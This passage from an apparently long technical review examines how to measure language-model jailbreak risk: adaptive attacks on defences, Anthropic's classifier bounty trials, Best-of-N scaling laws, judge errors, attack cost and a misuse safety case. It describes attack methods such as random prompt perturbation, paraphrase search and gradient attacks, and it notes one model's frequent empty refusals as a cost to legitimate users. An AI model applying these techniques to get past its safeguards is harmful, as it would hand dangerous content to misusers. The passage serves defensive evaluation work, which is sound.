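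The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are in red teaming. Someone who sends 1,000 variations of one idea has tested little more than one idea, and someone who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the last attempt than on the first. Counting people is often more sensible than counting prompts. Whichever is counted, the limit applies only to attempts like those in the test, and an attacker with a different method may succeed on the first try.

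### What better searches found

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, and their results show that success rates can differ greatly between attackers. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of attacks, or general search programs that took no account of the defence. Against one defence, which trains the model to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adapted search succeeded 96% of the time. The most resistant of four filters still let through 71% of attacks. The original rates may well have been accurate for the attacks used to measure them.

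A search's success rate also depends on how much information it has about the defence. One of the 12 defences runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether the model takes the same actions. A search program with no information about this defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full information succeeded 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human attackers succeeded in all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since a case counted as a success for them if any one of them broke the defence. But a developer who had run only the automated search would have wrongly concluded that nearly a third of those cases were secure. Nasr and colleagues conclude that anyone who evaluates a defence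 should try as hard as possible to break it.

Newer models resist old attacks much better, but adaptive attacks still work on them. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests and later added Fable 5.1. The attacker was an uncensored open-weight model. The table gives the share of attempts in which at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

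| Attack | How it chooses prompts | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Six fixed ways of disguising a request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasion | One rewording, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | Repeated rewording in the light of the replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Tree search looks 50 times as effective as static attacks against Opus 4.8 and about 140 times as effective against Fable 5. Those ratios are too high because Franco counts each of the six disguises as a separate attempt but a whole tree search, with all its prompts, as one. Even if the 80 static successes against Opus 4.8 all came from different requests, static attacks worked on only 1.0% of the requests. Counted by request, tree search is at least 8 times as effective against Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as effective against Fable 5. Adaptation clearly helps,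 though part of the gain may come from sending more prompts.

Fable 5.1 is newer than Fable 5 but did worse under both attacks that Franco used on it. Some of the difference may be due to his switch to a newer attacking model by then, and he considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. At the least, a developer can't assume that an older model's test result holds for its successor.

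A success rate against one known technique is narrower still. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5's new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique behind the US export controls in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only that technique, and attackers can use others.

### The trials of constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has run some of the largest red-teaming exercises with human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that screen a model's prompts and replies. A language model generates the filters' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got detailed answers to ten forbidden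 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

About 183 people took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as that model gave, no report answered more than five questions. However, the prototype was hardly usable, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

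One report's apparent universal jailbreak relied on a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had triggered. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because they were testing the classifiers. An estimate of the chance that the whole system fails would have to include it, since a real attacker could also have used the error.

None of the 183 people succeeded. If we treat them as a random sample from a larger group, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another member would succeed with similar effort is 1.6%, or about sixteen people in a thousand.

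In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two. One of them had found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another method to be borderline. One in 339 is 0.3%, which is below the limit of 1.6%, so the public result does not contradict the earlier one. The comparison is rough, because the questions were different and an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough.

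*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports another null result, for a later system meant for everyday use. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak. They did find one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the older design, which had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts.

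Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the new system is the most robust they tested. It may be, but finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence of that. At the old rate, that many attempts would have yielded 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of at most one, even if the attempts were independent.

An intermediate version is the clearest example of how much the result of a search depends on the attacker. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a method that got it to answer all the questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

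### What counts as a success

All these figures also depend on how testers define and recognise a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the testers collected 392 replies to each request and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful. For the second, they collected a single reply. If every reply had just a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

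They then sent Llama 2 7B Chat a set of plainly worded requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies very random, and got at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, but much of that method's apparent success may come from repeated tries.

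The requests themselves may not be harmful. That earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, some of which only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers harmless requests gets a high "attack success rate" without doing anything wrong.

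Most studies use a language model to judge the replies, and judges make mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of harmful replies that the judge recognises, and $u$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly calls harmful. The expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + u(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Let $t$ be the fraction of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and $u$ the fraction of failed attacks that it counts as successes. For the first model, $t = 0.9$ and $u = 0.3$, so the measured success rate is 60%. For the second, $t = 0.76$ and $u = 0.16$, so the measured success rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

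False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If one attack in a thousand succeeds, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies but also 1% of harmless ones, the measured success rate is about 1.1%. More than nine in ten of the reported successes are false alarms.

An adaptive attacker makes this worse, because a search for replies that the judge labels harmful also finds replies that it mislabels. Sharma and colleagues found that their red teamers mostly exploited the grading rather than the filters. Some reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points because of their length. Nasr and colleagues had similar problems with automatic judges and checked their successful attacks by hand.

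Judges also miss real successes. In Anthropic's public trial, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. Franco's five judges saw only replies that a faster program had already flagged, so they could remove false alarms but not recover successes the program had missed. He also found that about a fifth of the confirmed harmful replies opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, then mostly gave the harmful content anyway. A judge who reads only the opening would miss these.

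The number of judges who must call a reply harmful can reverse a ranking. When Franco required only one of the five, persuasion and tree search together succeeded most often against Opus 4.8, at 10.39%, compared with 9.91% for Fable 5.1. When he required all five, the rates were 1.37% for Opus 4.8 and 4.11% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule, but it also returned an empty reply to 44% of the prompts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that got an answer, tree search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Refusing to answer stops an attack, but a model that refuses often may also turn away legitimate users, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

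A harmful reply may also be less useful than it looks, since an attacker who hides a request from the filters may get instructions that don't work. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of these correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing success rates first state the attacks' goals, what the attackers may do and what counts as success, and then measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each method. They do not object to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure.

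### A lower bound on effort

When competent people search hard and find no attack, the developer learns something about how much work an attack takes. If searchers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour of work, then finding none in 1,736 hours gives a 95% upper limit on that rate of about 3 per 1,736 hours. Attackers like Cunningham and colleagues' red teamers would then need at least about 580 hours on average to find one.

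The assumption is doubtful, because those hours were spread across many people. The 183 active participants in the first trial averaged about 26 hours each, and they may never get as far as one person who works for 4,720 hours. Attackers learn as they work, and all four complete successes in the public trial came in the last two days. The bound is therefore more reliable for a crowd of part-time attackers than for a small team that works on one system for months.

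Real attackers may also find the work harder than the participants did. Anthropic points out that its automatic grader gave much quicker feedback than a criminal could get, since a criminal would have to try the instructions to learn whether they were right. It also left the classifiers unchanged during the public trial, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger them and fix the weaknesses those people find. On the other hand, Sharma and colleagues paid participants as soon as they got answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, and think a larger reward might have led to more powerful attacks.

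A developer who reports that a search found no successful attacks should say who the attackers were, what they knew about the defence, which tools they had, how long each worked and what counted as success. Readers can then judge whether the attackers they worry about are better equipped.

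## How attack success grows with attempts, computation and money

An attacker's chance of success depends on how many attempts they make, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Attack success rate at N (ASR@N) is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. A plot of ASR@N against $N$ shows how the success rate changes as attempts increase.

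If every attempt on every request succeeded independently with the same probability $\theta$, ASR@N would be $1-(1-\theta)^N$, the formula for an attacker who draws prompts blindly. With $\theta$ at 2.8%, it would reach 94% after 100 attempts. But some requests are easier to attack than others. If there were four equally common kinds, on which a single attempt succeeded 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of the time, the average would still be 2.8%, but ASR@100 would be only 43% and ASR@10,000 would be 91%. Attacks on the easiest requests succeed within a few dozen attempts, and after that the attacker is working only on harder ones. Putting the average $\theta$ into the formula therefore overestimates ASR@N whenever requests differ in $\theta$ and $N$ is more than one.

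### The power law in Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how attack success grows with the number of attempts, up to 10,000. Their program makes small random changes to the surface of a harmful request, sends it, and tries new changes until the model gives a harmful reply. It needs no access to the model's internals and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. They ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and checked by hand the replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful.

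Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once, unaltered. With altered requests, it gave harmful answers to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% within 10,000 attempts. A run of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

For many models the curve roughly followed a power law,

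$$-\ln(\mathrm{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b},$$

which is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. Hughes and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted ASR@10,000 for text with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were too low for the models with the highest final success rates. They found the law by looking at the curves, not by deriving it, but they did find evidence that requests differ. Requests that took many attempts on one model usually took many on the others too, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

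### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar law from an assumption about how requests differ. Their method, SABER, starts with a small test in which a tester makes $n$ attempts on each request and counts the successes, $k$.

It would be natural to estimate each request's success probability as $k/n$. But a request with no successes in 100 attempts would then get a probability of zero, and the tester would predict that it resists forever, even if its true probability is one in 500. Feng and colleagues instead assume that the success probabilities of all the requests come from a Beta distribution, with density

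$$\frac{\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a success probability very close to zero. Under this assumption, the chance of $k$ successes in $n$ attempts on a randomly chosen request is

$$\binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\; n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

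A maximum-likelihood fit then finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most probable. A request with no successes now counts as evidence that some probabilities are low, but it does not determine how low.

A request with success probability $\theta$ survives $N$ attempts with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)},$$

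where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $N$ the second factor is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

The exponent is $\alpha$ because the requests for which all $N$ attempts fail are mostly those with a success probability below about $1/N$, and the share of a Beta distribution below $1/N$ is roughly proportional to $(1/N)^\alpha$. When ASR@N is close to 1, the formula nearly matches the law that Hughes and colleagues found, with $b = \alpha$.

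The tester already knows ASR@n from the small test. Dividing the law at $N$ by the law at $n$ cancels the constant and leaves what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.4$ and attacks have succeeded on 20% of requests after 100 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the remaining 80% by $0.1^{0.4}$, or 0.398, which leaves 32%. The predicted ASR@1000 is therefore about 68%. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it would be about 50%, so two models with the same score at 100 attempts can have very different scores at 1,000.

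This shortcut is accurate only when $n$ is large compared with $\beta$, which it isn't in the example. A Beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.4$ that gives exactly 20% at 100 attempts has a $\beta$ of about 134, and the exact formula gives 57% at 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues supply a correction for such cases. In their experiments the fitted $\beta$ was never much above 16, so the shortcut caused little error, but a developer whose model resists most attempts should use the exact formula.

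The test of the anchored estimator covered twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. Each combination included 10,000 attempts per request, so the true ASR@1000 was known. Predictions from 100 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the method that estimates each request separately. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but 1.66 is the mean of the twelve errors in its results table.) In half of the combinations the true rate was above 97%, which makes a good prediction easy. In the other six, the mean error was 2.5 points and the largest was 6.05.

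The fits also explain why the better of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random surface changes succeed less often at the first attempt than ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a specially trained language model. By 15 attempts the random changes are ahead, and by 1,000 they succeed on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM, according to one of the judges. ADV-LLM has an $\alpha$ of 0.16, which means that it almost never works on a large group of requests, whereas the random changes have an $\alpha$ of 0.37. To halve the share of requests on which the attack has not yet succeeded, an attacker needs $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts, which is about 6.5 times as many with the random changes and 76 times as many with ADV-LLM.

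### How far the forecast can be trusted

The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the twelve cases. It could still be wrong in two opposite ways, which are hard to tell apart in a test with 100 attempts. If a given attack can never break a fraction $\pi$ of requests, ASR@N levels off at $1-\pi$ instead of approaching 1. But in such a test, a request that never succeeds looks the same as one that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts.

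The other possibility is that very hard requests are rarer than the Beta distribution implies. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) proposes a model in which the logarithms of the success probabilities roughly follow a bell curve. The exponent of ASR@N then rises with $N$ instead of staying fixed, so the surviving requests disappear faster and faster. In Biroli's experiments, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Biroli fitted both laws to 100 attempts on two small Qwen models and extrapolated to 10,000. Biroli's law typically misjudged the surviving share by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta law by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. This would fit Feng and colleagues' observation that SABER's errors tend to be underestimates.

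Most of Biroli's runs added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do. A human audit of one model also found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful. The new law also predicted better with a stricter judge, so the conclusion about its shape is more reliable than the success rates. Biroli offers an explanation for reports that growth eventually becomes exponential. Every finite set of requests has a hardest one, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the curve follows the simple formula for a single $\theta$.

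All these laws assume independent attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that Hughes and colleagues' data don't quite meet this condition, because their program worked in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success. The attempts also have to differ, because sending a prompt a thousand times amounts to one attempt if the model always gives the same reply. As a quick check, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by $N$.

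False alarms also accumulate with repetition. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the test only looked for refusal phrases, compared with 50% when a language model judged the answers and 42% in an informal manual review.

A forecast also assumes that the attacker never learns or switches methods. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with another known technique, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274, which no one could have predicted from the original curve.

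Feng and colleagues stress that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe a particular set of requests, attack, model and judge. ASR@N is an average over that set of requests, so an attacker who wants the answer to one specific question may have a much better or worse chance of success than the average.

Finally, the curve assumes that nobody stops the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $\theta$, and each failure leads to an account ban with probability $d$. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

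$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)d}.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $\theta = 0.001$, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts with no risk of a ban has a 63% chance of at least one success. If each failure has a 1% chance of leading to a ban, the attacker's chance drops to 9% per account. With ten accounts, it rises back to about 61%.

### What a single refusal conceals

Angell and colleagues, whose repeated requests to small open models often succeeded eventually, also found a more efficient way to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to a fixed request. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample replies from the altered model, and correct for the alteration with importance weights. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires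 access to the model's weights, which a developer has but an ordinary customer of a closed model doesn't.

These probabilities depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For one request, Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million, but for the most effective paraphrase it was 19%. An attacker would need about a million tries on average with the original wording and about five with that paraphrase. The attacker doesn't know in advance which paraphrase works, but trying each of the 25 five times takes only 125 attempts.

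*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability of a harmful reply from the model's own predictions instead of sampling. Its program follows at most two likely next tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 possible openings of a reply. A judge labels each opening, and the program adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Four open models refused all 100 test requests when they always chose the most likely token, but the probability of a harmful opening was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

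Eight tokens show little more than whether the model is starting to comply, but the measure agreed fairly well with full replies. Its rank correlation with the share of harmful replies ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across 540 combinations of request and known jailbreak template for each model.

A low probability of a harmful response to the plain request doesn't guarantee a low probability under attack. When Kapoor and colleagues tried 18 jailbreak templates and took the highest harmful probability for each request, the Qwen models scored about 0.91 and Mistral-7B 0.78, reversing their order on the plain requests. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.144. The ordinary success rate was 100% for both Qwen models and Mistral-7B, so it did not separate them.

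### Counting computation instead of attempts

One attempt can take far more computation than another. Sending a ready-made template takes a single run of the target model, while a gradient-based attack, which uses the model's internals to improve a prompt, may test more than a hundred candidate changes before each attempt. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots attack success against floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Reading or writing $L$ tokens with a model of $P$ parameters takes roughly $2PL$ operations, and computing gradients takes about another $4PL$.

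A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request, for every budget from one to ten queries. The table gives the computation, in trillions of operations, at which the curve first reaches 50% success on 200 HarmBench requests. In the refinement attack, another language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal.

| Model | Gradient attack | Refinement attack | Template attack |
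|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
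| Qwen3 4B with safety training by reinforcement learning | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

"Not reached" means only that ten queries were not enough, and Hughes and colleagues went on for a thousand times as long.

Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The later stages, which train it to give preferred answers and to solve problems with checkable answers, made it easier to attack. Within ten queries, template attacks succeeded on 50% of requests to the fine-tuned version and 90% of requests to the final version. A developer who tests only an intermediate version could therefore overestimate the safety of the released model.

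Larger Qwen2.5 models cost more to attack. From the smallest to the largest, the cost rose 20-fold for the gradient attack and 2.8-fold for templates. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, and every run of it costs about 15 times as much. Most of the 20-fold increase therefore reflects the price of running the model rather than a need for more steps. The gradient attack's success rate within ten queries did fall, from 99% to 73%, while that of templates only went from 99% to 94%. (An attacker can also develop a prompt on a small model and try it on a larger one, which avoids most of the cost.)

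After extra safety training, attacking Qwen3 4B took somewhat more computation with templates and refinement, but much less with gradients. For template attacks, the computation needed for 50% success varied about fivefold between categories of harm, with cybercrime needing the least and harassment the most. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the extra training increased the attacker's average success per unit of computation. An average over all categories can therefore improve while some of the more serious harms become easier to obtain.

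The absolute figures may be unreliable. Ehghaghi and colleagues say their totals include the judge's computation, but many totals in the table are lower than the judge alone would need for one attempt. The judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per attempt, which takes about 32 trillion operations by the formula above.

### The work factor, and when a high cost deters

Ehghaghi and colleagues took the idea from cryptography, where the work factor is the amount of computation needed to break a system. A 128-bit key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. An attacker who tests a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find the key. Adding one bit doubles that time and makes almost no extra work for the user. The key is secure enough for the user because breaking it, though possible in principle, is not feasible.

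Language models are nowhere near this. The gradient attacks took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for each set of 200 requests, which is 3 to 10 cents per request if an hour costs $2. These estimates are also less settled than those in cryptography, where an established cipher's work factor reflects the best attack experts have found in years of public effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues used three standard attacks, none adapted to a particular defence, and expect adaptive attacks to do better. Breaking one cryptographic key usually doesn't help an attacker break the next, but a universal jailbreak works on many requests, so its cost is spread across them. Timm and colleagues therefore give a dollar cost for each universal jailbreak they find.

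Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a developer doesn't need perfect robustness if attacks cost more than they are worth. SABER's Beta distribution makes it possible to work out when that happens. Suppose an attacker gains $V$ from a success and pays $c$ per attempt. It is worth continuing as long as the next attempt has a better than $c/V$ chance of success. After $n$ failures on a randomly chosen request, that chance is

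$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n},$$

which falls with every failure because the request is probably a hard one.

Feng and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 4$ in a simulation. With these values, and if a success is worth $10, an attacker who pays one cent per attempt gives up after about 400 failures, and such attackers succeed on 85% of requests. At ten cents, they give up after about 36 failures and succeed on 61%. At a dollar, they don't start, because the first attempt has a 9% chance of success and is worth only 91 cents. The second tenfold increase in cost therefore prevents many more successes than the first.

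If a success is worth a million dollars, though, the same attacker will make about 400,000 attempts at a dollar each and succeed on 99% of requests. A high cost can deter spammers and petty fraudsters, who gain little from each reply and often have cheaper methods, but it won't deter a well-funded group that needs the answer to one question about weapons. This calculation doesn't estimate how many people would spend that much.

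Computation alone is unlikely to add a dollar to the cost of each attempt while attacking a request costs a few cents, but account bans could. If one failure in ten leads to a ban and a new account costs the attacker $10, each failed attempt costs an extra dollar on average.

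## Estimating real misuse from a population of attackers

A high cost per attempt deters some attackers and not others, so the harm a model does in a year depends on how many people attack it, and which people. For each type of attacker $i$, let $N_i$ be the number of attackers, $m_i$ the number of attempts each of them makes in a year, $q_i$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $d_i$ the average damage from a success. The expected damage for the year is

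$$\sum_i N_i\, m_i\, q_i\, d_i,$$

and leaving out $d_i$ gives the expected number of successes. An attempt here is a whole project, such as a fraud or a break-in, and may involve thousands of prompts. Success needs a definition too, because many people who get forbidden instructions from a model could never carry them out.

The following numbers are imaginary, and each attacker makes one attempt in the year.

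| Type of attacker | Number | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| Skilled | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| Expert teams | 5 | 80% | 4 |
| Total | 100,505 | | 39 |

The skilled attackers carry out more successful attacks than the casual ones, who outnumber them 200 to one. The overall success rate, about 0.04%, does not match the rate for any of the three groups.

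No red team could measure the casual attackers' rate directly. Anthropic's first classifier trial gave an upper limit of 1.6% per person, which would allow 1,600 successes among 100,000 people. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 people to try and all of them to fail.

Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. If a casual attacker's success costs $1,000, a skilled attacker's $100,000 and an expert team's $10 million, the expected damage is about $42.5 million, and the five teams cause 94% of it. A new filter that halves the success rates of casual and skilled attackers but doesn't hinder the teams would prevent 45% of the successes but only 3% of the damage.

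### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could estimate such a total for novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. In its example, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, would give novices real help with some kind of large-scale harm. An attempt means spending more than two weeks trying to cause that harm. The developer estimates how much the safeguards lengthen an attempt and how many novices would give up as a result.

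Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the answers out of the guarded assistant, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards, whereas ASR@N counts attempts on single requests.

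Real bans would interrupt the test, so the developer only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. It sets the size of the penalty using results from a separate team that tries to open new accounts despite identity checks. The developer then combines and extrapolates the curves into $E(r)$, the time a person needs to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests. This time varies from person to person.

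Experts estimate the remaining quantities. A time-cost curve $p(t)$ gives a novice's chance of success after working for a time $t$. There is one such curve for novices without the assistant and another, based partly on tests of what the assistant can do, for novices who have the unguarded version. The willingness-to-pay distribution $f(t)$ describes how long novices are prepared to work, so the payment is in time rather than money. With $a$ attempts a year and damage $D$ per success, the expected annual damage is

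$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt.$$

To get the curve for the guarded assistant, let $Q$ be the number of harmful requests per week that a novice would send to the unguarded one. After $r$ requests, that novice has worked for $r/Q$ weeks. With safeguards, getting equally far takes $E(r)$ longer:

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(r/Q).$$

The uplift, the increase in risk that comes from the AI system, is $R$ with the guarded assistant minus $R$ without any assistant. (The paper's formula for the risk without an assistant contains the curve for the unguarded one, presumably a misprint.)

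Suppose that 20 novices attempt the project each year, and anyone who finishes it has a 10% chance of success. With the unguarded assistant, the project takes 100 requests at ten a week. If 40% of novices are willing to work for ten weeks, the expected number of successes is $20 \times 0.4 \times 0.1$, or 0.8 a year. If evading the safeguards adds 20 weeks and only 5% of novices would work for 30 weeks, the expected number falls to 0.1. Without an assistant, the project takes 40 weeks. If 3% of novices would persist that long, the expected number is 0.06. The assistant's uplift is therefore 0.04 successes a year with safeguards and 0.74 without them.

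The safeguards in this example delay people but never stop them for good, so they work only if people give up. The result is therefore very sensitive to the share of novices who are unusually persistent. If 10% of novices, rather than 5%, would work for 30 weeks, the uplift rises from 0.04 to 0.14.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. They leave most of the details to experts. The table gives a plausible way to make each assumption conservative.

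| Assumption | How it could fail | Conservative choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work | Some harms need only a few requests | Use the model only for slow projects |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are evenly spread | A capable assistant may attract more attackers | Use the highest plausible number |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers share jailbreaks | Let red-teamers use jailbreaks that are public or for sale |
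| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It may also make a success more damaging | Use a high value for the damage |
| Novices send the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded assistant | They may skip requests that the safeguards block | Let red-teamers fulfil the requests in any order |
| Novices need a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | Some stages of the project need more | Use the highest number that any stage needs |

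A cautious estimate uses a low baseline. The formula subtracts the risk without the assistant, so a developer who exaggerates what novices can do alone will underestimate the uplift.

The red team should also be better than the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them large sums for success, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer. As in Anthropic's public trial, the red-teamers would learn immediately whether an answer is correct. But too much caution makes the estimate useless. If each of six choices overstates the risk by a factor of two and the errors multiply, the total is 64 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry about "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

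The estimate then becomes part of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated threshold. The developer argues that the assistant can cause this kind of harm only by helping novices along the path the developer has studied, that the tests and the model overstate the risk, and that the safeguards will be kept working. It also promises to keep testing after release and, if the estimate approaches the threshold, to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month. In an example simulation, risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless, so responding within a month was fast enough, but it would be far too slow for a harm that takes a few days.

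The argument is clear about what a developer has to show, but many of its claims rest only on "expert assessment", including the claims that the requests are representative and that the model's parameters are conservative. Clymer and colleagues call the model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model also covers only novices, so in the imaginary population above it would miss the expert teams, who cause most of the damage.

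### Nine models of cybercrime

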